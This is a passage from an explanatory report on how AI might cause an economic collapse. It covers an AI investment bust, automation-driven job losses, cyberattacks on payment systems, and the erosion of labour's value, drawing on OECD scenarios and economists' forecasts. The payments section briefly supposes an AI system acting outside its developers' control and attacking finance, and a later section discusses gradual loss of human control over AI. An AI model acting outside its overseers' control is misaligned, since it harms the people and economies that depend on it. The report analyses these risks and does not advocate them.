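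The three economists disagreed about what might make a bust worse. Furman observed that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions, and events in 2026 support him. Technology shares in rich countries have fallen by about 20% since June, yet the OECD has raised its growth forecasts. Bernstein worried more about opaque borrowing and circular deals, which could spread losses beyond shareholders.

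They also differed on whether the federal government would help. Krugman predicted that if the bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would not agree on any extra spending or tax cuts. Furman declined to predict what President Trump would do, but pointed to his aggressive response to the pandemic and suggested he might want to sign stimulus cheques again. Bernstein noted that the government was already running a deficit of more than 6% of GDP. Krugman's forecast matters most if Bernstein is right about the debt, because the government might then have to rescue lenders as well as support households.

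Earlier booms partly support both Furman and Bernstein. The dot-com crash ended in the mild recession of 2001, when American output fell by only 0.3%, because shareholders took most of the losses and banks stayed sound. The railway boom ended far worse. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in September 1873 after it couldn't sell enough bonds for a new line to the Pacific, and other banks and railways failed after it. The American downturn that followed lasted more than five years. Railways did change the economy as much as their promoters promised, so people who lend too much money to build a technology can lose it even when the technology proves useful.

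Today's boom looks more like the railway boom than the dot-com boom in its reliance on debt. In The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*, Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, described how a bust could spread. If returns came too slowly, AI share prices would drop and borrowers would struggle to refinance their loans. Some would default, and the losses would spread to investors who had themselves borrowed, then to private credit funds and banks. Big technology companies' borrowing rates have already risen relative to those of other safe borrowers since the start of 2026, and more of the technology companies that borrowed from private credit funds are failing to pay. These are signs of strain, but they are far from a banking crisis.

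### The OECD's bad case

The OECD's warnings have become more specific during 2026. In March, it said disappointing returns on AI investment could trigger a wider fall in markets. In June, it called for stress tests that include a sharp drop in AI share prices, according to Wealth Professional's *Middle East conflict pushes OECD to slash global growth forecast*. In December, it published a simulation with numbers.

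The simulation combines two shocks. In the first, oil and gas prices stay at their current high level for another year because of the conflict in the Middle East, and energy exports from the Gulf are a fifth lower than expected. In the second, share prices around the world fall by 20%, and investors demand half a percentage point more interest on risky or long-term loans. Together, the shocks lower global growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028.

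The OECD's main forecast is 3.3% growth for both years, so the world economy would still grow by 2.6% and then 2.7%. Some countries might fall into recession, but the world as a whole would not, and nothing in the scenario resembles the Depression. The OECD calls these calculations "illustrative simulations", according to TASS's *OECD raises 2026 global GDP growth forecast to 3.2%*, and gives no probability for the scenario.

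The 0.7 points also can't be used to estimate the damage from an AI bust alone, because much of the effect may come from oil. When shares crash and people spend less, inflation usually falls and central banks cut interest rates. In the OECD's scenario, the oil shock pushes inflation up, so central banks have to raise rates by about another half a point during a slowdown. An AI bust without an energy crisis would be easier to fight, especially since more than half of central banks have raised rates since March, which gives them more room to cut.

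But a 20% fall in share prices is mild. American shares fell nearly three times as far in 2007–09, and technology shares have already dropped by 20% this year. The simulation also doesn't appear to include the chain of defaults that Scarpetta described, except through the higher interest rates. A crash in which several large lenders failed would probably be much worse.

A crash could make it cheaper or more expensive for the American government to borrow. In a normal crash, frightened investors buy government bonds, which lowers the government's borrowing costs. AI companies now compete with the Treasury for the same buyers, so an AI bust would also free up money for government bonds. But hedge funds hold close to record amounts of these bonds, largely bought with short-term loans. If their lenders asked for the money back, the funds would have to sell quickly, as they did in March 2020,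 and the government's borrowing costs could rise just when it needed to spend.

Other forecasts are harder to test. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford academic writes that the bursting of the bubble is a matter of "when, not if", and that it will damage retirement savings and consumer confidence and possibly cause a recession. The prediction has no date, so a continuing boom cannot refute it.

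### Why the jobs might not come back

Furman worries most about employment after a bust. He said it "terrifies" him that firms might lay people off in a recession and then use AI instead of rehiring them.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and could buy an AI system that does the work of 20. In a good year it may decide not to, because reorganising the department would upset the staff and delay claims. Then, in a recession, it loses customers and lays off 20 clerks. When business recovers, it has to choose between hiring 20 people and buying the AI. The AI is now much more attractive because most of the disruption has already happened, and if the insurer buys it, the jobs lost in the recession are permanently gone.

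Something like this has happened before. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied occupations that were vulnerable to automation between 1990 and 2017. According to the Columbus Post's summary, about 88% of the fall in the share of Americans working in these occupations took place during recessions or in the months around them, though the three recessions themselves made up only about a tenth of the period. So automation that seems gradual over decades can arrive in a few short bursts, which would also help explain the jobless recoveries after the 1990–91 and 2001 recessions.

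The 88% figure describes when the jobs disappeared. It doesn't show that recessions increased the total, because firms might have cut the same jobs a few years later anyway. Timing still matters to workers, because clerks laid off in the same month as clerks at every other insurer compete for very few vacancies.

An AI bust might not protect workers from being replaced. Investors would lose faith in the technology and firms would have less money to spend, but this would hold back AI less than it would factory robots, because firms have to buy robots in advance and can rent AI by the month. A bust could even make AI cheaper. The data centres would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and new owners who had bought them at a fraction of the original cost could charge less. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, has suggested that competition between similar AI models could also push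 prices down, which would hurt developers' profits but help employers who want to replace staff.

Some evidence goes against Furman's fear. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reported in October 2026 that AI had brought no financial benefit to American companies outside the technology industry. According to Truthdig, some firms have begun to spend less on AI and rehire people. If AI can't do the work, a recession won't change that, and firms will need staff again when their customers return. The fear is more serious if the bust happens because AI is too cheap to be profitable than if it happens because AI doesn't work well enough.

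Furman's mechanism is the most plausible way for an investment bust to become a collapse as defined here. US unemployment rose by five percentage points in 2007–09. If employers refilled only half of the lost jobs after a similar recession, about four million Americans would still need a different kind of job once sales had recovered. That alone would not be a depression, but these people would have less to spend, and more jobs could disappear in each later recession until the loss was large and permanent.

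### If payments stopped

A person using AI to break into computers, or an AI system acting on its own, could attack the financial system. The OECD said in December that AI systems can cause real damage even while developers are still testing them, according to HuffPost Greece. It estimated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could cost tens of billions.

Such a loss is small for a large economy. Even $50 billion is less than 0.2% of a year's American output. The OECD is more concerned that a successful attack could lead depositors to withdraw their money, or banks to lend less, which would leave households and firms short of credit.

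When customers lost confidence in Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, they withdrew $42 billion in a day, close to a quarter of its deposits. Banks lend out most of their customers' money, so none keeps that much cash. A bank that has to sell loans or bonds quickly to raise cash may get a poor price and lose money. An attack on one bank could cause a healthy bank to fail this way if enough of its customers feared that theirs was next.

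Central banks know how to deal with that part of the problem. In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to the customers who were due to pay for them. The Federal Reserve lent the bank more than $20 billion overnight, and the fault was soon fixed. A cyberattack, too, would leave banks' loans as good as they were the day before, unlike in 2008, when many loans were bad, so the central bank could lend freely until the computers worked again.

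Recovery would be much harder if nobody could trust the records. A bank that loses its computers for three days can restore them from copies, but it can't safely pay anyone if it doesn't know which of its balances are correct. If the errors went back months, the copies would be wrong too. Broken encryption would create a related risk, because banks use encryption to check that payment instructions are genuine. The US National Security Agency warned in the week of the OECD's report that leading laboratories had reported unspecified discoveries that threaten the encryption protecting sensitive data. Regulators in several countries are pressing banks to adopt stronger encryption faster.

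A malfunction could have effects similar to those of an attack. Many banks rent computers from the same few cloud companies and may come to rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could stop them all at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Most of the machines were working again in about a week, and there was no recession.

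Trading systems carry a different risk. Markets rely on disagreement, so that when one fund wants to sell, another wants to buy. If most funds used similar AI models, they might all try to sell at the same moment and find no buyers. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that within twenty. Exchanges now pause trading when prices drop too far, which gives people time to step in. Such a crash would do more lasting harm if investors had borrowed heavily, because a fund that has to sell at the bottom to repay its lenders misses the recovery.

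The main reason to doubt that any of this would cause a depression is that past failures of the payment system have lasted hours or days. A failure that cut American economic activity in half would have to last about seven months to cost 29% of a year's output, the amount lost between 1929 and 1933. Shorter stoppages do less harm than their length suggests, because people make many of the delayed purchases later.

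A hostile state at war might attack repeatedly to keep payments or electricity from recovering. Most other attackers have reasons not to go that far. Criminals want a bank to keep working so that it can pay them, and a government that wrecked the American economy in peacetime would damage its own exports and savings. An AI system acting outside its developers' control might have no such reasons, and this is where the economic worry overlaps most with the usual concerns of AI safety.

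### Which of these have official bodies put numbers on?

Officials have modelled a market crash in some detail. The OECD gives a range for the direct losses from an attack, but no figure for its effect on growth.

| Source | Assumed shock | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| OECD simulation, December 2026 | World share prices fall 20%, borrowing costs rise, energy stays expensive | Global growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
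| Federal Reserve stress test, 2026 | American share prices fall about 58%, house prices 30% | Output falls 4.6%, unemployment reaches 10% |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | A crash on the scale of the dot-com bust | American households lose over $20 trillion, growth about 2 points lower |
| OECD on cyberattacks, December 2026 | An attack on critical infrastructure | Tens of billions per incident, no figure for growth |

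The Federal Reserve's test is the harshest of these, but it doesn't model AI failing to pay off, and the OECD's simulation isn't specific to AI either. So even for the better-studied route, there is no published official estimate for a crash that starts with AI companies and spreads through their lenders.

The OECD says the economic effects of AI-related cyberattacks could be significant but are hard to estimate. This is fair, because economists can measure what people did after past stock market crashes, but no attack has ever stopped the payments of a large economy for weeks. The lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is small.

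The OECD also notes that growing cyber threats could slow AI adoption and limit companies' profit growth. A serious attack could therefore convince investors that AI won't earn back its cost. Banks would then face nervous depositors and falling share prices in the same week, a combination that neither the OECD's simulation nor the Federal Reserve's test includes.

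## Could human labour lose its value for good?

In the slow route to a collapse, people lose their wages because machines can do every kind of work more cheaply, but output keeps growing, unlike in *Robots Are Us*. People could also lose influence over governments and firms that no longer need them, making it harder to get a share of that output in other ways.

Most of this depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which economists who study this route usually define strictly, as machines that can do all the work people are paid to do, including plumbing and nursing.

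### Too many workers, too few factories

AGI would in effect add workers to the economy. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Matthew Barnett (2025) argued that these workers could multiply much faster than the things they work with. He pointed out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

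He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labour (people plus AI workers), K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Since a is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. The next table uses made-up values of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. Its last two rows reduce b to 0.3 and add land, whose supply is fixed, with an exponent of 0.1.

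| What grows | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 10 times, capital 2 times | 5.3 times as large | 47% lower |
| The same, and technology doubles | 10.5 times as large | 5% higher |
| Labour and capital 10 times | 10 times as large | Unchanged |
| Labour and capital 10 times, land fixed | 7.9 times as large | 21% lower |
| Labour and capital 1,000 times, land fixed | About 500 times as large | 50% lower |

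In the first row, the economy is five times bigger and each worker earns about half as much. If all the new workers are AI, people make up a tenth of the workforce, and their share of output drops from 60% to 6%. Wages here are measured by what they can buy, so the formula already accounts for cheaper goods.

Barnett thinks that AGI would also help to build factories and make discoveries, so wages could hold up or even rise for many years. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, it would be about 10^129 times higher after 30,000 years, a multiple far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, land and energy limit production, and each expansion of the AI workforce lowers wages.

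Land limited production for most of history. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* that people were disposable until the Industrial Revolution made labour scarce, and that AI may reverse this. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers raised pay again. AI workers would remove that floor, since they need energy instead of food. A human body uses about 100 watts. If a machine could do a person's job on that much power, its electricity would cost roughly 40 cents a day at American prices, not counting the hardware.

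Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. He calls these odds guesses. He based them on the argument above and on factors that might protect wages, such as regulation, customers who prefer to deal with people, and distrust of AI managers.

A one-in-three chance within 20 years looks too high, even for someone who expects AGI soon. If bare survival costs $2,000 a year, then by his formula, with the values in the table, cutting a $60,000 salary to that level would take nearly 5,000 times as much labour, with no extra capital and no better technology. Machines that could multiply the workforce that fast would presumably build factories as well. Wages could fall faster under a different formula, but the gap is very large.

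The longer-term forecast is harder to dismiss. At 18% a year, a rate from one of Korinek's models, output would grow about 15-million-fold in a century, but it would surely run into limits on land and energy long before then.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. On this principle, two parties both gain from trade if each does the work for which it gives up less other output than the other party would, even if one of them is better at everything.

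Suppose a robot can clean 20 rooms or write 100 reports in an hour, and a person can clean 2 rooms or write 1 report. For each room it cleans, the robot gives up five reports, but the person gives up only half a report. So it makes sense for the person to clean and the robot to write.

The person has a job, but the robot could clean the same two rooms in six minutes. If the robot's time costs $100 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $10 an hour. If robots become common and their time costs $1 an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour.

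Barnett accepts that people could always find something useful to do, but argues that this doesn't guarantee they could live on the pay. Whether they could depends on how scarce the machines are. An hour of human work stays valuable as long as every machine is being used for something worth more.

### Why wages might rise before they fall

Wages may well keep rising until machines can do nearly everything. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but also estimates that more automation would raise average wages. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces the labour share if firms can switch fairly easily from people to AI, but it reduces wages only if they can switch much more easily than existing estimates suggest. Between those two levels, workers get richer, but more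 slowly than owners.

This is reassuring about the next few years if AI resembles past technology. It is little help in predicting the effects of AGI, which by definition could replace people in any task.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens as machines approach that point. It ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. Output needs some of every task, so automation has two opposite effects on pay. It raises productivity, which makes the tasks only people can do more valuable, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay.

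People stay scarce, and earn more than machines, as long as the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. This threshold is 50% if there is as much capital as labour, and 91% if there is ten times as much. In the second case, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as that share approaches 91%. Strong wage growth would therefore be poor evidence that wages were safe.

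Investment in new machines raises the threshold, so the result depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise for ever |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything, after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
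| AGI in 5 years | Everything, after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, a wage collapse leaves pay about 64% below its initial level, while output in the AGI scenarios goes on to grow by 18% a year. A $60,000 salary would fall to about $21,000. The loss would be catastrophic for most households, but the remaining pay would be well above subsistence.

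In the model, workers do worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and human labour stops being scarce after 25. Wages do better if AI speeds up scientific progress, or if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the years up to 2030 in more detail. It comes from an institute run by Anthropic and attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the average wage is 9.7% higher. But more people are out of work, so workers' total income is only 0.5% higher, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. Workers'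 share of total income falls from 60% to 45%.

Within those averages, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 33.6% higher, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. That advantage might not last. In slides from 2026, Korinek expects self-replicating robots to devalue physical work "soon" after AI devalues office work. Wages in the model also depend on how quickly investment responds. If it responds weakly, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than without AI.

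### A floor under wages

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, offers a more comforting answer. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Producing energy and food is bottleneck work, while supplementary work might include hospitality and live performance.

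In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Either way, the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker limits their pay, as the robot's hourly price did for the cleaner. Wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If machines had 99 times the computing capacity of all human workers, labour would get at most 1% of income.

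Even so, total wages never fall below what they were before computers. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would gain from sending them. A competitive economy would already have made any such gain, so workers outside the zone must earn at least as much. This holds for workers as a group, though some could still lose a great deal.

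Restrepo's model is closer than it looks to Korinek and Suh's, in which wages collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is exactly the wage in an economy with no automation at all. Restrepo's floor is similar, because his starting point is an economy without any computing. Today's workers earn more than that because machines already make them more productive, so wages could fall below today's level in either model.

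Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also make this criticism in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper. They say it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation, and that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

The floor also holds only if there is enough land and energy. Workers in the zone without AGI would have to compete with AI companies for both, which is also Barnett's worry. Restrepo concedes this but expects AI to increase the supply of such resources. He also shows that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though this would help little for someone who owns no land.

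Thompson and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that the labour share would reach zero. Human effort is part of what people pay for in sport, and people spend more on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. If the owners of AI spent much of their wealth on things they wanted other people to provide, wages could keep growing. Restrepo replies that few patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of superhuman ones. He is probably right about much of medicine, but his reply doesn't apply to football. However, everyone who lost other work would compete for the jobs that remained.

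### Would governments still serve people they didn't need?

Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people "vastly better off", because wages are only one source of income. In his earlier essay, Barnett also listed government benefits and charity as sources. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in predicting a good outcome.

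Most people could not live on investments alone, at least with today's distribution of wealth. The poorer half of American households owns roughly 2.5% of the country's household wealth. Most people would therefore depend on the government to tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds. Two works published in 2025 argue that governments might stop doing so.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, assumes that AI will replace workers from the most junior upwards until firms need hardly anyone. It also assumes that states and firms have invested in people largely because people were useful to them. Governments built schools because they wanted productive taxpayers, and firms paid well to attract staff. If AI brought in the money instead, that incentive would disappear. People could no longer threaten to strike, so they would have little power to demand what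 they had lost.

Restrepo, who groups the essays with other "world-building exercises", also expects the economy to stop needing people's work, but his concern is the effect on their sense of purpose. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, whereas in an AGI economy their work would not be missed.

The premise about taxes fits the United States fairly well, since the federal government relies mainly on taxing pay. But governments also spend heavily on people who don't work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired Americans, cost about 9% of GDP. Retired people get these benefits because they vote, and because younger voters expect to retire one day.

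So the argument must also assume that votes would lose their power. A leader who ignores an election today needs thousands of officials, soldiers and police officers to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, the leader would need far fewer. This is possible, but a country would have to replace its security forces with machines and fail to keep control of them, which is a much bigger step than automating offices.

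*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, rests mainly on the premise that the economy, the state and culture have served people partly because they depended on human participation at every step. Hazra and colleagues cite the paper for the idea that AI could weaken both people's direct control, through votes and purchases, and the indirect influence they have by taking part.

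The paper argues that people could end up without control even if no AI system rebels. Competition contributes to this, because a firm or ministry that keeps people in charge may be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Each therefore has a reason to replace them, even if nobody wants the overall result. Losses in each area also make the others worse. For instance, AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws while AI-generated media influenced what voters wanted.

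Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued on LessWrong that this is implausible if developers learn to make AI systems do what people want at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems for advice, and the systems could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist.

Kulveit and his co-authors' emphasis on competition suggests an answer to Greenblatt's objection. Even if AI systems served their owners perfectly, they would serve some owners against others, and a person without money would have a weaker system than a large company. The objection is strong if most people have capable AI and some wealth, but weaker if they have lost both before they notice the problem.

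*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a wider split on this question. Some experts expect people to give up control gradually as AI replaces them in the economy and in politics. Others think people will always take part in the economy, even if only as owners and consumers.

The second group can point out that a retired teacher's shares have the same legal protection as a billionaire's, and billionaires want that protection to last. But it doesn't help people who own no assets, and it isn't certain even for owners. Barnett says expropriation is possible, and Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders in AGI companies could acquire overwhelming political power.

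### The comparison with oil-rich states

Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", the idea that countries with oil or minerals often end up with bad governments. A government that gets its money from oil can neglect its citizens.

Equatorial Guinea fits the argument well. After oil production rose sharply in the 1990s, its output per person became one of the highest in Africa, but much of the population stayed poor. The same president has ruled since 1979. Norway, which was a stable democracy when it found oil, doesn't fit the argument. It has saved much of the revenue in a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion.

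The statistical evidence is also disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the revenue. Their finding supports Drago and Laine's mechanism, since the harm appeared when rulers got the money directly. But it mainly concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, and the countries that lead in AI include several long-established democracies.

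Qatar is harder for *The Intelligence Curse* to explain. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens. The citizens, whose labour the country needs much less, receive free healthcare and well-paid government jobs. If usefulness decided how a state treats people, Qatar would treat its foreign workers better than its citizens. Membership of the political community seems to matter more, though Qatari citizens have little say in government.

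That should worry people in poor countries most. An American who loses their job can vote for a party that promises to tax AI companies, but a garment worker in Bangladesh can't vote in American elections, and her country may have no large AI companies to tax. If machines made clothes more cheaply than she could, Bangladesh would lose its main export and depend on foreign generosity for help. The slow route could therefore permanently lower incomes in some countries, even if rich democracies shared their gains at home.

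### Could people recover what they lost?

After an ordinary recession, people who lost their jobs are still useful to employers. Falling wages and interest rates make it cheaper to hire and invest, and firms rehire when sales recover. On the slow route, lower wages bring back few jobs if machines cost even less.

Wages could still recover if machines remained unable to do some tasks. When Korinek and Suh model a bout of automation, investment eventually makes workers scarce again, and wages start to rise after about nine years. With full automation, wages do not recover. Slowing automation brings workers significant gains in their model, but society would have to give up a growing share of output.

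Redistribution could restore incomes at any time if someone had the power and the will to do it. The danger is that people lose their wages and their political power together. If voters lost their influence before they won a share of the profits, a later government would have no need to offer them one. An automated police force would also make a revolt much harder.

Delay also has a financial cost. In the AGI scenarios, the stock of capital eventually grows by 18% a year. At that rate, a household that had $10,000 invested and saved as much of its returns as other owners did would have about $270,000 after 20 years, while a household with no investments would still have nothing. Giving families a small stake in AI companies early could therefore replace a good part of their lost wages.

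### Is it a collapse if output rises?

A permanent loss in the value of human labour counts as a collapse here if most people's incomes fall on the scale of the Great Depression or never recover. Falling wages alone are not enough, because people may have other income. A fall in labour's share of total income is not enough either, because that share can approach zero without anyone's pay dropping.

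| Possible future | Wages | Most people's income | A collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's floor holds at today's level | Stay level | Stays level or rises | No |
| Full automation in Korinek and Suh's model, without redistribution | Fall by about 64% | Falls for good | Yes |
| The future that Barnett and colleagues expect | Collapse | Rises | No |
| *The Intelligence Curse* comes true | Collapse | Falls for good | Yes |

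Output grows in all four cases, so GDP wouldn't show which one was happening. Korinek pictures the future as two parallel economies, one human and one AI. Separate statistics for the human economy might show a depression that doesn't appear in total GDP.

The definition leaves out an outcome that many people would consider a disaster, in which everyone receives a generous income from a state they can no longer influence, much as Qatari citizens do now. People might also lose the sense that anyone needs them, which Grey and Segerie list as a risk even for those who are safe and comfortable. This outcome could become an economic collapse whenever the people in control decided to stop paying.

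## How likely do economists and forecasters think it is?

Most economists expect the American economy to keep growing at about its usual pace, or noticeably faster if AI improves rapidly. A typical economist's bad case is a few years of weak growth. A minority see a real chance that a large part of the population will stop working. Hardly anyone has asked a large group of experts for the probability of a collapse, so any estimate has to rely on what they say about growth and jobs.

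*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed answers, which were collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

Experts earned $100 an hour for the survey, which took about eight hours, but only about one in 40 of the 4,866 invited ended up in the sample. People willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may be more excited or more worried about AI than their colleagues. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but they couldn't correct for interest in AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, describes the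 69 as "leading economists", but only two came from the group of Nobel Prize winners and other well-known names that the researchers had tried to recruit.

### Three speeds of AI progress

Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
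| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robotaxis that drive anywhere people can | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; robots that help in any home or factory | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

In the scenarios, AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. But the scenarios don't specify how many firms would use these abilities, so a respondent could imagine the rapid scenario and still expect regulators and cautious managers to delay adoption for years.

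The researchers then asked respondents to forecast the economy, both in the future they expected and in one with rapid progress. These are the economists' median answers.

| | Recent level | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
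| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

None of these columns shows a collapse. Growth of 3.5% would be a little slower than in the boom after the Second World War, and the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. Economists said they expected such capable machines to have so little effect because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity much, power stations and data centres are slow to build, and the population is ageing.

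The labour share in the last column is almost the same as the 46% in the Citrini memo. In the memo, the share falls to that level within four years, during a crash, while in the economists' forecasts the fall takes 25 years and growth speeds up. By their medians, output in 2050 would be about 2.3 times its 2025 level, so workers' total pay would rise by nearly 90% despite their smaller share.

The typical household's income would rise by only 24% from its 2023 level while output more than doubled. AI experts expected an even wider gap, with growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 and a median income of $95,000. This comparison is rough because the median forecasts for growth and income may come from different people, but the forecasts look much more like an Engels' pause than a depression.

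### Ten million missing workers

In the rapid scenario, labour force participation is forecast to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% by 2050. It also falls in the slow scenario, to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing, so Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect as the 4.2-point difference between the two forecasts. With 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million.

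The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects labor force participation to stay at about 62% until 2050. The economists expect lower participation even in the slow scenario, so most of their disagreement with the office must be about something other than AI.

Unemployment hardly changes in any column, but it leaves out people who stop looking for work, so the share of adults with jobs is a better measure. That share was about 60% at the start of 2025, and the two medians imply it would be about 52% in 2050 under rapid progress, a 14% fall in jobs per adult. The rise in unemployment during the Great Depression implies a fall of about 22%, but that fall took four years and had nothing to do with ageing.

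### Where a collapse would show

A median is a poor guide to disasters, because half of the respondents could expect something far worse without changing it. For several questions, respondents also gave a 10th percentile, which they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below, and a 90th percentile, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers combined everyone's answers into a single range of possible outcomes.

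| Economists' answers | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 10th percentile | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Chance that growth averages below zero over five years | 4.9% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Participation, 10th percentile | 57.3% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| Chance that participation is below 45% | under 1% | about 1% | about 4% | about 14% |
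| Unemployment, 90th percentile | 7.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 10.7% |

Economists thought rapid AI progress would make a shrinking economy slightly less likely, whereas people who believe in the displacement spiral expect it to make one more likely. Most of the economists evidently either didn't expect such a spiral or thought governments and investors would prevent it.

Average growth below zero for five years would still be serious, and it hasn't happened in the United States since demobilization after the Second World War. But an economy that shrank by only 1% over the five years would also count, so the chance of a depression must be lower than the 3.5% to 7.2% in the table.

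The survey can't show how much lower. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's three growth figures, and bell curves make extreme events almost impossible. For an economist who gave the median answers for 2030, which were 1%, 2.5% and 4%, the fitted curve puts the chance of negative growth at 1.6%. It puts the chance of output falling by 4% a year for five years, which is roughly what happened from 1929 to 1934, at about one in 70 million. Nobody in the survey gave that last figure. It follows from the shape of the curve, and few economists would defend it.

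The participation figures are more alarming. If participation fell to 45.5% and unemployment were 6%, only 43% of adults would have jobs. That is 24% fewer than in the economists' slow scenario for the same year, a larger shortfall than the Great Depression caused. So a typical economist thinks that if AI progress is rapid, there is about a one-in-ten chance of depression-scale job losses by 2050, though spread over decades.

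Whether this would be a collapse depends on why people had stopped working. One economist wrote that AI might make Americans "so wealthy that people prefer leisure", while others expected people to drop out because nobody wanted their skills. Participation would fall by the same amount in either case, so the 4% chance in the table, which covers all speeds of AI progress, is closer to an upper limit on the chance economists give to a collapse in jobs by 2050 than to an estimate of it. The equivalent figure for AI experts is 7.5%.

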